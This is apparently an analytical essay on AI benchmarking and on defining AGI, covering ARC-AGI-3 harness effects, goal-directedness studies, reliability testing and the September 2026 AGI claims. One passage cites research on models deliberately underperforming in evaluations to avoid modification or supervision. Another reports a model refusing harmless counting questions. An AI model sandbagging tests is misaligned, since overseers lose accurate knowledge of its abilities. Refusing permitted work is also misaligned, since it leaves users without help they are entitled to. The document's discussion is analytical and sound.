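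OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own measurements soon supported it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize released in September 2026, compares the standard harness with a "provider adapter" that keeps reasoning and compacts long conversations. Both runs used ARC Prize's unpublished "semi-private" games. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies.

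| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run with the standard harness cost $26,098. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

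Oddly, the no-effort setting scored twice as high as low effort in the standard column. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it would do some of that thinking privately and lose it. In the adapter column, the differences are small and don't follow the order of effort, so they are probably noise.

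### What each harness shows

An interactive test can't score a model without a harness, because something has to describe the screen to the model, pass its move to the game and decide what goes into the next prompt. Even carrying nothing forward from one prompt to the next would be a choice about memory, and a bad one for a player that has to learn. The standard harness is deliberately plain, but a model running in it is still an agent, so ARC Prize was comparing two agents built on the same model.

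ARC Prize says that the two harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models through a common interface, where each must choose what to write down, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize defended its standard set-up as the fair way to compare companies, and part of the dispute was about whether it had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. OpenAI believes that a benchmark always measures settings along with the model, and that discarding a model's reasoning makes it look less able than it is.

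OpenAI's reading is better for judging exploring, modelling, goal-setting and planning, the four abilities ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. The adapter runs show that Astra could do all four almost perfectly, and its lower score with the standard harness seems to come mostly from information lost between moves. ARC Prize still has a point, because taking good notes is a real ability. Astra was fairly good at it, and invented a compact shorthand for the games that could record the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced in a single line.

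Better memory alone doesn't guarantee a high score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% even with its reasoning kept, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Astra needed better weights as well as a better harness to reach 99.9%. We can't sensibly divide that score between the two, just as we can't say how much of a field's area is due to its length.

The dispute also makes ARC Prize's findings from May harder to interpret. The models failed to carry lessons from one level to the next, which we would expect if their reasoning was discarded after each move. Some of their other mistakes, such as mistaking an unrelated game for Breakout, seem more likely to come from the models themselves. Somebody would have to rerun the same models with their reasoning kept to find out which mistakes have which cause.

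The human testers got one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level. They were prompted to stop after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30. They had no scratch pad and could not run code. But they could remember their reasoning between moves, and in this respect the adapter is closer to their conditions than the standard harness is. With either harness, an AI has an advantage over them because it can reread an exact record of its recent moves. A third harness, PRO-LONG, went well beyond the human conditions by letting Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together.

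### When the harness already knows the game

When people build knowledge of the games into the harness, they deserve more of the credit for the score. To make this point, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It is a small, practical version of Block's tape machine, and the credit for its score belongs to the people whose moves it replays.

Other harnesses are harder to classify. Researchers at Duke University designed one that let the model search its own history with Python code, and they looked at three of the public games while designing it. In a variant of one game they hadn't seen, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, but in another it scored 0% either way. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that engineered harnesses are not a useful measure of progress towards AGI, because their success doesn't carry over to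 new games.

That conclusion now looks too sweeping. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it used a harness from Nvidia. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexis Fox, one of the Duke researchers, and her co-authors won the competition's first prize for papers. Their method lets a model search a complete record of what it has seen and done, which is useful in most jobs. The adapter is even more general, because keeping reasoning and summarising long conversations give the model no hints about any game. So when Astra works out a rule with the adapter, it is fair to credit the weights with that ability.

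Training can also prepare the model itself for a test, which is harder to detect than a hint in the harness because people can read the harness's code. Models receive ARC's older puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned them or named the benchmark. The foundation took this as a sign that the training data contained a lot of ARC material.

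The choice of harness can change which model comes first on the same benchmark of unfamiliar games. Faisal gives results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter too.

### Having an ability and using it

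A system can also fail to use an ability for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how fully models use the abilities they have towards a goal they have been given. Their measure is:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of random choices, and R* is the result the model would get by fully using its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. Random choices average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 19 cm, and the model averages 18 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 3/4. A weak model can still score 1, because the formula compares each model's result with what its own abilities would allow.

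To estimate that potential, Everitt and colleagues tested each part of a task separately. In a simulated world of three to five blocks, a model could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of about 10%. In one task, the model had to stack the two tallest blocks. Suppose the second- and third-tallest blocks are 10 cm and 9.5 cm tall. With one reading of each, the shorter block will appear taller about 36% of the time. Averaging ten readings of each reduces this to about 13%.

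The other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In the harder versions, the model also had to build the towers while the environment sometimes changed its actions at random or inserted an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask for each number of blocks. They then simulated how well each model would have done on the larger task if it had performed every part as well as it did in isolation.

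Most models did not use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the others when it also had to decide what to build.

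Longer conversations can make a model less accurate, which might explain the shortfall without reference to goals. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they organised the work themselves. So they mostly kept their ability to measure in the longer conversation, but failed to apply it without a reminder. A harness that supplied the reminder would have raised their scores without adding to their knowledge.

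The paper suggests that this failure shows a lack of motivation, which is less clear. Judging when a rough figure is good enough is also an ability, and a fully motivated model could still be bad at it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't close the gap. The models may also have been pursuing another goal, since developers often train them to be brief and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with careful measurement, and their formula measures only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt.

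In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a row of buttons that gave different random rewards. The models had 50 presses to earn as much as possible. A good player has to try buttons that may turn out to give low rewards. Under a standard rule called UCB, the player scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for rarely tried buttons, then presses the one with the highest score.

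Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out this rule, do the calculation and act on it. The model identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. After a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried. The researchers call this the gap between knowing and doing. In a related test with ten buttons, the model left an average of a third of them untried.

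But two changes narrowed the gap. When the researchers told the models to try every button once at the start, an instruction that a harness could supply, the largest model did nearly as well as the UCB rule. Reinforcement learning, which changed the models' weights, also made the two smaller models better players.

These findings are about old models. Gemma 2 came out in 2024, and the newest model Everitt and colleagues tested was from early 2025. They also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3. That benchmark's games contain no randomness, so the result doesn't repeat either experiment, but a player that settled early for the first thing that worked could hardly have done so well. The reluctance to explore was therefore not a permanent feature of LLMs.

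*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that as models become more capable, success in a test is weaker evidence of what they are aiming at. It cites work on models that underperform during evaluation, arguably to avoid being modified or supervised. Like the grandmaster who loses to her son on purpose, a model that did this would get a low score because it was pursuing a different goal from the tester's.

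### Reasoning or typing

Another dispute from 2025 was over whether models had failed a test because they couldn't reason or because they couldn't write out a very long answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) used puzzles whose size the researchers could increase step by step, for example by adding disks to a stack that the solver must move from peg to peg. It compared reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's V3. On small puzzles, the direct models did as well or better with less output. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero, and the paper presented this as a sign of fundamental limitations.

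*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the tests for the models' failures. It argued that the models had hit limits on output length, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution is not necessarily difficult. It called for tests that can "distinguish reasoning from typing". According to its human co-author, Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

The shortest solution to the disk puzzle, known as the Tower of Hanoi, takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. But a program of a few lines can generate the solution for any number of disks. A student who wrote that program would have shown that she understood the puzzle, even if she lost her place while listing the moves by hand. She would fail a test that accepts only the list, whereas a harness with a code interpreter would let her run the program.

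We would also expect small slips to produce a collapse to zero. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will complete the 10-disk puzzle about 36% of the time and the 15-disk puzzle practically never, even though its accuracy on each move is the same. The critics' case about fundamental limitations therefore seems strong. But the original result still has some value, because a person who relies on a system without tools will suffer from its slips whatever their cause.

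The results come from models available around the start of 2025. Since then, Claude has written most of the Riemann proof, with Lean available to reject faulty steps. This shows that errors need not limit what a system can achieve when something in the harness catches them, though it doesn't show that current models can copy out a million moves without an error.

### Right once or right every time

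Some tests try to measure the model without a harness. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models short questions, no tools and only one turn to answer, so that the results would reflect the model itself. The questions are meant to be easy for people. One shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in a family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

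The exam measures dependability as well as best performance. Kelly and colleagues put every question to each model six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. The measure is severe, since one wrong answer out of 24 in a family leaves one question with c = 5 and lowers the family's score from 100% to 5/15, or 33%.

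| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right all 16 times. Small differences in single-try scores become large ones when every try must be right. If each try had the same independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The best models did better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions.

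For the most part, the models had the skill. When one correct answer in 16 was enough, the top 12 models solved between 99.3% and 100% of the families. Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version at least once, but there were few errors on the other three versions, so the failures didn't come from a general inability to judge positions.

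Some failures were refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues reasonably count a refusal as a failure, since a model shouldn't refuse a harmless question about coffee mugs. But we can learn almost nothing from a refusal about whether the model could have counted the mugs.

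Vision was the weakest area and accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More thinking helped little with it. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score for being right every time rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. This is some evidence of a real limit in how well models see, in addition to the lapses.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had gotten wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks. It is also unclear whether people would do better. Four people tried one question from each family, and the final exam included only families where at least three of them had succeeded. Even on those questions, people's individual answers were right only 90.8% of the time, below the best models' scores for a single try. Nobody tested the same person 16 times, but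 Claude Opus 5.5, which had a similar rate on single tries, scored only 63% when it had to be right every time, so people might be inconsistent too.

How many successes we should ask for depends on what we want to know. One success can show that a system has an ability if luck is very unlikely to produce that success. One proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough, even if Claude had failed a hundred times before. One correct count of four coffee mugs proves much less, because a guess would often be right. Someone who plans to leave an agent alone with a company's payroll needs to know how often it fails, however impressive its best work is.

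### Reporting a score

Newspapers and companies often report scores without the details needed to interpret them. When GPT-6 Astra appeared, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which admits it made the same comparison, points out that Astra's score came from the provider adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far higher than Sol's score.

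TNW, citing an investigation by *Fortune*, says that OpenAI also changed five of the scores in its launch announcement after publishing it. On one test of hacking skill, Sol's result rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a level of reasoning effort that OpenAI doesn't sell. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel told *Fortune* that such revisions are routine, because the model version, settings and harness often keep changing until the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score.

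A useful report would give the exact version of the weights and the harness, the tools, what information the system could carry between steps, the reasoning effort and the number of tries. It should also specify whether the score is an average, the best of several runs or the share of tasks the system got right every time. For Astra's best result, the report would state that GPT-6 Astra, at high effort, scored 99.9% on 55 semi-private games, and that this was the highest of six scores at different levels of effort. It would also state that the model used OpenAI's adapter, which kept the model's reasoning and summarised long histories but did not let it run code.

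## Has artificial general intelligence arrived, and does the answer depend on agency?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model qualified as artificial general intelligence, or AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Chen and colleagues had argued in February that weaker models already had general intelligence. Yet Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose 2026 report lists several of the year's mathematical breakthroughs, call current models "not yet general enough". They all know roughly what the models can do, but they disagree, mostly about what a system must do to qualify as AGI, and agency is only one of the requirements in dispute.

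### The case that it has

Chen's group define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They set no exact threshold, because any would be arbitrary. But in passages quoted by Daily Nous, they say that people clearly have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator clearly lacks it, however well it multiplies.

In much of their argument, they reject requirements that nobody would impose on a person. As Johnson describes their argument, a system with general intelligence can make mistakes and know nothing about whole fields, and it needn't work like a human brain or surpass people. A good surgeon who can't read music and misremembers her own phone number still has general intelligence. So false statements don't disqualify an LLM unless there are so many that it can't do most tasks.

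They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. Johnson mentions a study from March 2025 in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, a higher rate than for the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. In February, Chen's group held that the leading LLMs had reached the expert tier.

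Chen's group infer intelligence from this evidence by inference to the best explanation, as we do with other people. We conclude that a colleague is intelligent because this explains what she says and the problems she solves better than luck or copying would. The group add that no single test is decisive but that evidence accumulates. They conclude that, to whatever extent individual people have general intelligence, current LLMs have it too.

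*Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion among philosophers on Leiter Reports, includes a commenter's complaint that comparing LLMs with individual people is unfair. Chen's group don't expect an LLM to match specialists in every field, since no person does. But an LLM has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and the commenter would expect a human with those resources to do at least as well. He likens the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and claiming to have achieved flight. But the projectile falls short of a bird's flight because it can't turn or land on a branch, not because firing it took too much energy. Similarly, if an LLM can do what people do, its energy use is a reason to call it inefficient rather than to deny that it is intelligent.

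The evidence has become much stronger since February. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis belongs in the superhuman tier, and so does the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced in September. AGI Society lists Astra at 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. It also lists Astra at 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These lower scores are hard to interpret without knowing how ordinary people would do, but they suggest that mathematical discoveries are poor evidence of equal ability elsewhere.

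Chen's group, though, never required the superhuman tier. Their case depends on breadth at an ordinary human level, and by that standard it looks good. It is less clear that this establishes AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply, objects that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". AGI has acquired other meanings, such as the ability to outperform most adults at their jobs, which nobody expects of a typical seventeen-year-old even though she has general intelligence.

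### What people have meant by AGI

People have disagreed about whether AGI must be autonomous for nearly as long as the term has existed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who described systems that would rival the human brain and be "usable" in almost any operation that otherwise needed human intelligence. Shane Legg independently suggested the same term in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, which instead described AGI systems as having a reasonable degree of "autonomous self-control". Legg also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which lists ten mental faculties that an AGI should have. The list includes planning, under executive functions, but not autonomy.

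OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin gives the company's definition more briefly as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which leaves out autonomy and work.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares systems with skilled adults. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "competent" AGI must match the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" one must outperform everybody. Morris's group placed the systems of about 2024 at "emerging", below all four of these levels. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the tasks are non-physical but include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own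 thinking. The framework grades autonomy separately, so a company can give a system more freedom to act without raising its level.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, drawn from a leading theory of human intelligence. Each counts for 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

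Like Chollet, ARC Prize is interested in how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, requires a system to act, although Chollet's definition of intelligence doesn't.

| Definition | Breadth required | Must it act? | Must it be autonomous? | What is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks a person can do | Only by answering | No | Models |
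| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Yes | Yes | Whole systems |
| Levels of AGI | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Only as the tasks require | No, graded separately | Whole systems |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | Mostly by answering | No | Abilities of a named model |
| ARC Prize | Unfamiliar tasks | Yes, in ARC-AGI-3 | No, the prompt says to win | Learning ability, tested in a model with a harness |

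*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares several of these approaches and concludes that they measure different quantities. It applies them to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. More capable models can change some of these results, but they can't settle which quantity should define AGI.

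### Where agency decides the answer

OpenAI's charter has the only definition in the table that requires autonomy. A plain chatbot running Astra would fail this requirement, because it replies and then waits for the next message. A coding agent running the same weights might pass, because it can plan a job, carry it out and correct its mistakes. Under this definition, the answer depends on agency and applies to the model and harness together.

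The charter presumably uses "autonomous" in the weaker sense of working without step-by-step instructions, since employers seldom want staff who replace the company's aims with their own. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that human oversight and control of AI must last forever. An AI can be autonomous in the weaker sense and remain under human control, just as a head chef can run the kitchen all evening and still answer to the restaurant's owner.

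Will Conner sets a stronger requirement, that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals. If he is right, current coding agents may lack the agency to qualify, even if they can do everything else, because they usually wait for a person to set the main task. Chen's group reply that their oracle needs no goals to be intelligent.

But current systems seem to fail the charter's test for another reason. Much economically valuable work is physical, such as nursing, cooking and laying bricks. Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't establish that it outperforms people even at most desk work. Giving the same model more autonomy wouldn't necessarily make it better at these jobs, and could make its mistakes more damaging.

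### Learning, reliability and the body

GPT-5's most striking weakness in Hendrycks's scheme was in memory, not autonomy. It got the full 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 0 for storing new long-term memories, which includes remembering a story or applying a person's corrections consistently over time. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system which retains nothing new between sessions can be generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. If Hendrycks's group multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero overall.

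A harness that saves notes can supply some of what is missing. If it let GPT-5 pass every test of memory storage and changed nothing else, the model's total score would rise from 57% to 67% with the same weights. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether memory is in the weights or in a scratchpad, and that writing things down has worked surprisingly well. But Reynolds says models use outside records to "fake" persistence. Hendrycks's group would probably agree with Reynolds, since they want to test underlying abilities and avoid tasks a system can pass by compensating for a weakness.

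Brockman's view seems right if we are judging what a system can do. A forgetful doctor who keeps excellent notes can treat her patients well. But the notes have to contain the right things, and a new skill is harder to write down than a patient's allergy. The answer also depends on which definition we use. Somebody who can't form lasting memories could meet the definition from Chen's group but not the charter's, because he couldn't hold most jobs.

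In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so 57% is probably too low for Astra, but this improvement isn't evidence that Astra would score 100%.

A related problem is how efficiently a system learns. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to devour the entire internet. Chen's group answer this objection in a passage quoted by a commenter at Daily Nous, where they write that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who needed a single year. The two are equal at chess, but if both now took up Go, most of us would expect the faster learner to do better, and this is the ability that ARC Prize cares about.

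Astra's results are good evidence of that ability. In May, the best model ARC Prize analysed scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and in September Astra reached 99.9% with the harness that kept its reasoning. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize still cautions that a near-perfect score isn't proof of AGI. This is reasonable, since a player can master small, silent puzzle games without being able to learn a trade.

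Whether AGI has arrived can also depend on how reliable a system must be. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". On that definition, the inconsistency Kelly and colleagues found on easy questions could be a serious failing, unless people are just as inconsistent. Chen's group regard perfect reliability as a commercial demand that goes beyond what we ask of individual people.

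Other definitions give more weight to the body. Levels of AGI counts physical skill as extra breadth but doesn't require it, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score with much more emphasis on it:

G = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensory and motor score

A model that was perfect at every cognitive task but had no senses or movement would score 0.5, however autonomous it was. The equal weights make more sense for a household robot, but they seem hard to justify as a measure of intelligence, because a paralysed physicist would lose a large part of her score without any change in her ability to do physics.

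Even definitions that agree on all this may compare a system with different people. Suppose a model prepares tax returns better than 60% of adults but only 20% of accountants. It would beat the median in Burnell and colleagues' scheme, which uses a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Levels of AGI uses skilled adults, so the same model would fall short of "competent" there. Genewein and colleagues treat "competent AGI" as roughly median human level, which is easily confused with the median of skilled people. Todd prefers the skilled comparison because employers don't hire at random for most jobs. He is right if the aim is to judge whether a system can do a job, but most people couldn't work as accountants, and we don't conclude that they lack general intelligence.

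### The September announcements

Brockman was less definite than the headlines about him. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He told Stratechery that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

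Five days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

AGI Society, a research organisation, found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. Brockman left readers to decide whether Astra counted as AGI for them. He is right that the boundary is fuzzy, and Chen's group agree, but people can still say what they are measuring. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet we all know that baldness depends on how much hair a man has. A listener can't tell whether Brockman meant breadth, skill at work, autonomy or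 something else by AGI.

Both men also had a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI was selling Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the sensible point that when a definition's author profits from it, the definition is less suitable as a public standard, though not necessarily false. The same applies to an announcement that gives no definition, which outsiders are even less able to check.

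AGI Society checked Astra against a long list of proposed tests and found that none was generally accepted. Some, such as Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, would require a robot. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. AGI Society had evidence on Turing's imitation game only from earlier GPT models.

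### One system or several

AGI Society warns that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. Its example is the Navier–Stokes proof, which an internal model more capable than Astra found and Astra then formalised and verified. OpenAI announced the proof within days of the statements about Astra, so it was easy to take as support for them.

The achievements of different AI systems, taken together, describe the state of the field, but they don't show that a single system can do most of them. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra mastered the ARC games. Similarly, the staff of a university may between them speak forty languages, play the cello and repair a particle accelerator, but it would be a mistake to expect one professor to do all three.

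Chen's group can make their case from one leading model at a time, because each can converse, write programs and solve hard problems in many subjects. The argument that AI has now also reached their superhuman tier is easier to challenge, because its evidence comes from different systems. A company could answer that objection by putting several models behind one interface that passed each job to the right one. The combined system would have all their abilities, although no single model would.

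Another commenter at Leiter Reports raises a more basic question: "When we ask, is it intelligent, what is the 'it'?" He argues that something must be a distinct thing before it can have intelligence. He sees no natural reason to draw a line between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two people's conversations with GPT-5, and suspects that companies have encouraged us to see separate beings in what is really one mass of electrical activity.

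He is right that Chen's group should specify what they are judging, but his conclusion is too strong. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are different sets of weights, and replacing one with the other changes which problems get solved. That is as good a reason for a boundary as we have for many ordinary things, such as mountains. We can say that mountains exist and compare their heights even when it is unclear where one ends and the next begins. The boundary only has to suit the claim, so a claim about skill at algebra can be about weights, but a claim about carrying out a month's work has to include the harness.

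Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and the parts may be hard to separate. Testing the bare model would also reveal little about the product people use. They acknowledge that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. One way to avoid this is to credit the higher score to the system and not to the model. Similarly, a person can do more sums with a calculator than without one, and we can report both figures without deciding which is the person's real ability.

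### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would avoid many of these disputes by dropping "intelligence" and measuring generality. They reject the assumption that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and the assumption that success reflects a single inner capacity. They keep only the aim of doing well across many tasks. In their basic formula, a model's generality is its expected performance:

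E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here M is the model, Q describes how often each kind of task comes up, and f(M, t) is the model's success at task t, from 0 to 1.

Part of their evidence is that models with higher scores on the older ARC puzzles don't always rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is weak evidence against intelligence tests, since people may also vote for a friendly tone. Their argument from learning theory is better. Under standard assumptions, testing on n tasks instead of one makes the guaranteed limit on the error about √n times tighter, or about ten times tighter for 100 tasks. But this helps only if future tasks come from the same Q as the tested ones.

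They also notice that an average can mislead. Of two models that both average 50%, one might fail all the hard tasks and the other might fail half of everything, including tasks that are trivial. So they add a second measure based on how success changes with difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,  Γ = 1/S

In this formula, h is difficulty, ψ(h) is average success at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model succeeds at. S is large when successes are spread over a wide range of difficulties, and Γ is the resulting generality.

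By this measure, a model can become less general as it learns to do more. Suppose a model succeeds at everything up to difficulty 1 and fails at everything harder. Then S² is 1/12 and Γ is about 3.5. If the model improves until it can do everything up to difficulty 4, S² rises to 64/12 and Γ falls to about 0.43, an eighth of its earlier value, even though the model can still do everything it could before. So Γ measures how neatly successes cluster, and it can't replace a measure of how much a system can do. In Musser's article, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats level and generality as separate dimensions, and thinks that early LLMs were already general, though barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived at a low level years before Astra.

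Under the proposal by Dhar and colleagues, a tester measures success across tasks and doesn't have to find a capacity called intelligence inside the weights. The tester still has to decide what M is, and the formula is useful because it makes that choice easier to see. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's f is 0.627 with the standard harness and 0.999 with OpenAI's, although the weights are the same. Astra's generality therefore can't be given a value until somebody specifies a harness, and that value then describes Astra and the harness together.

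The choice of tasks in Q determines whether agency affects the score. If every task is a question, an oracle that waits for questions can score 100%. Suppose instead that a tenth of the tasks require noticing a problem that nobody has mentioned, such as a school's falling attendance on Fridays, and starting work on it. The oracle can then score at most 90%, however good its answers are. Chen's group and Conner could agree to measure generality and still disagree about whether those tasks belong in the test.
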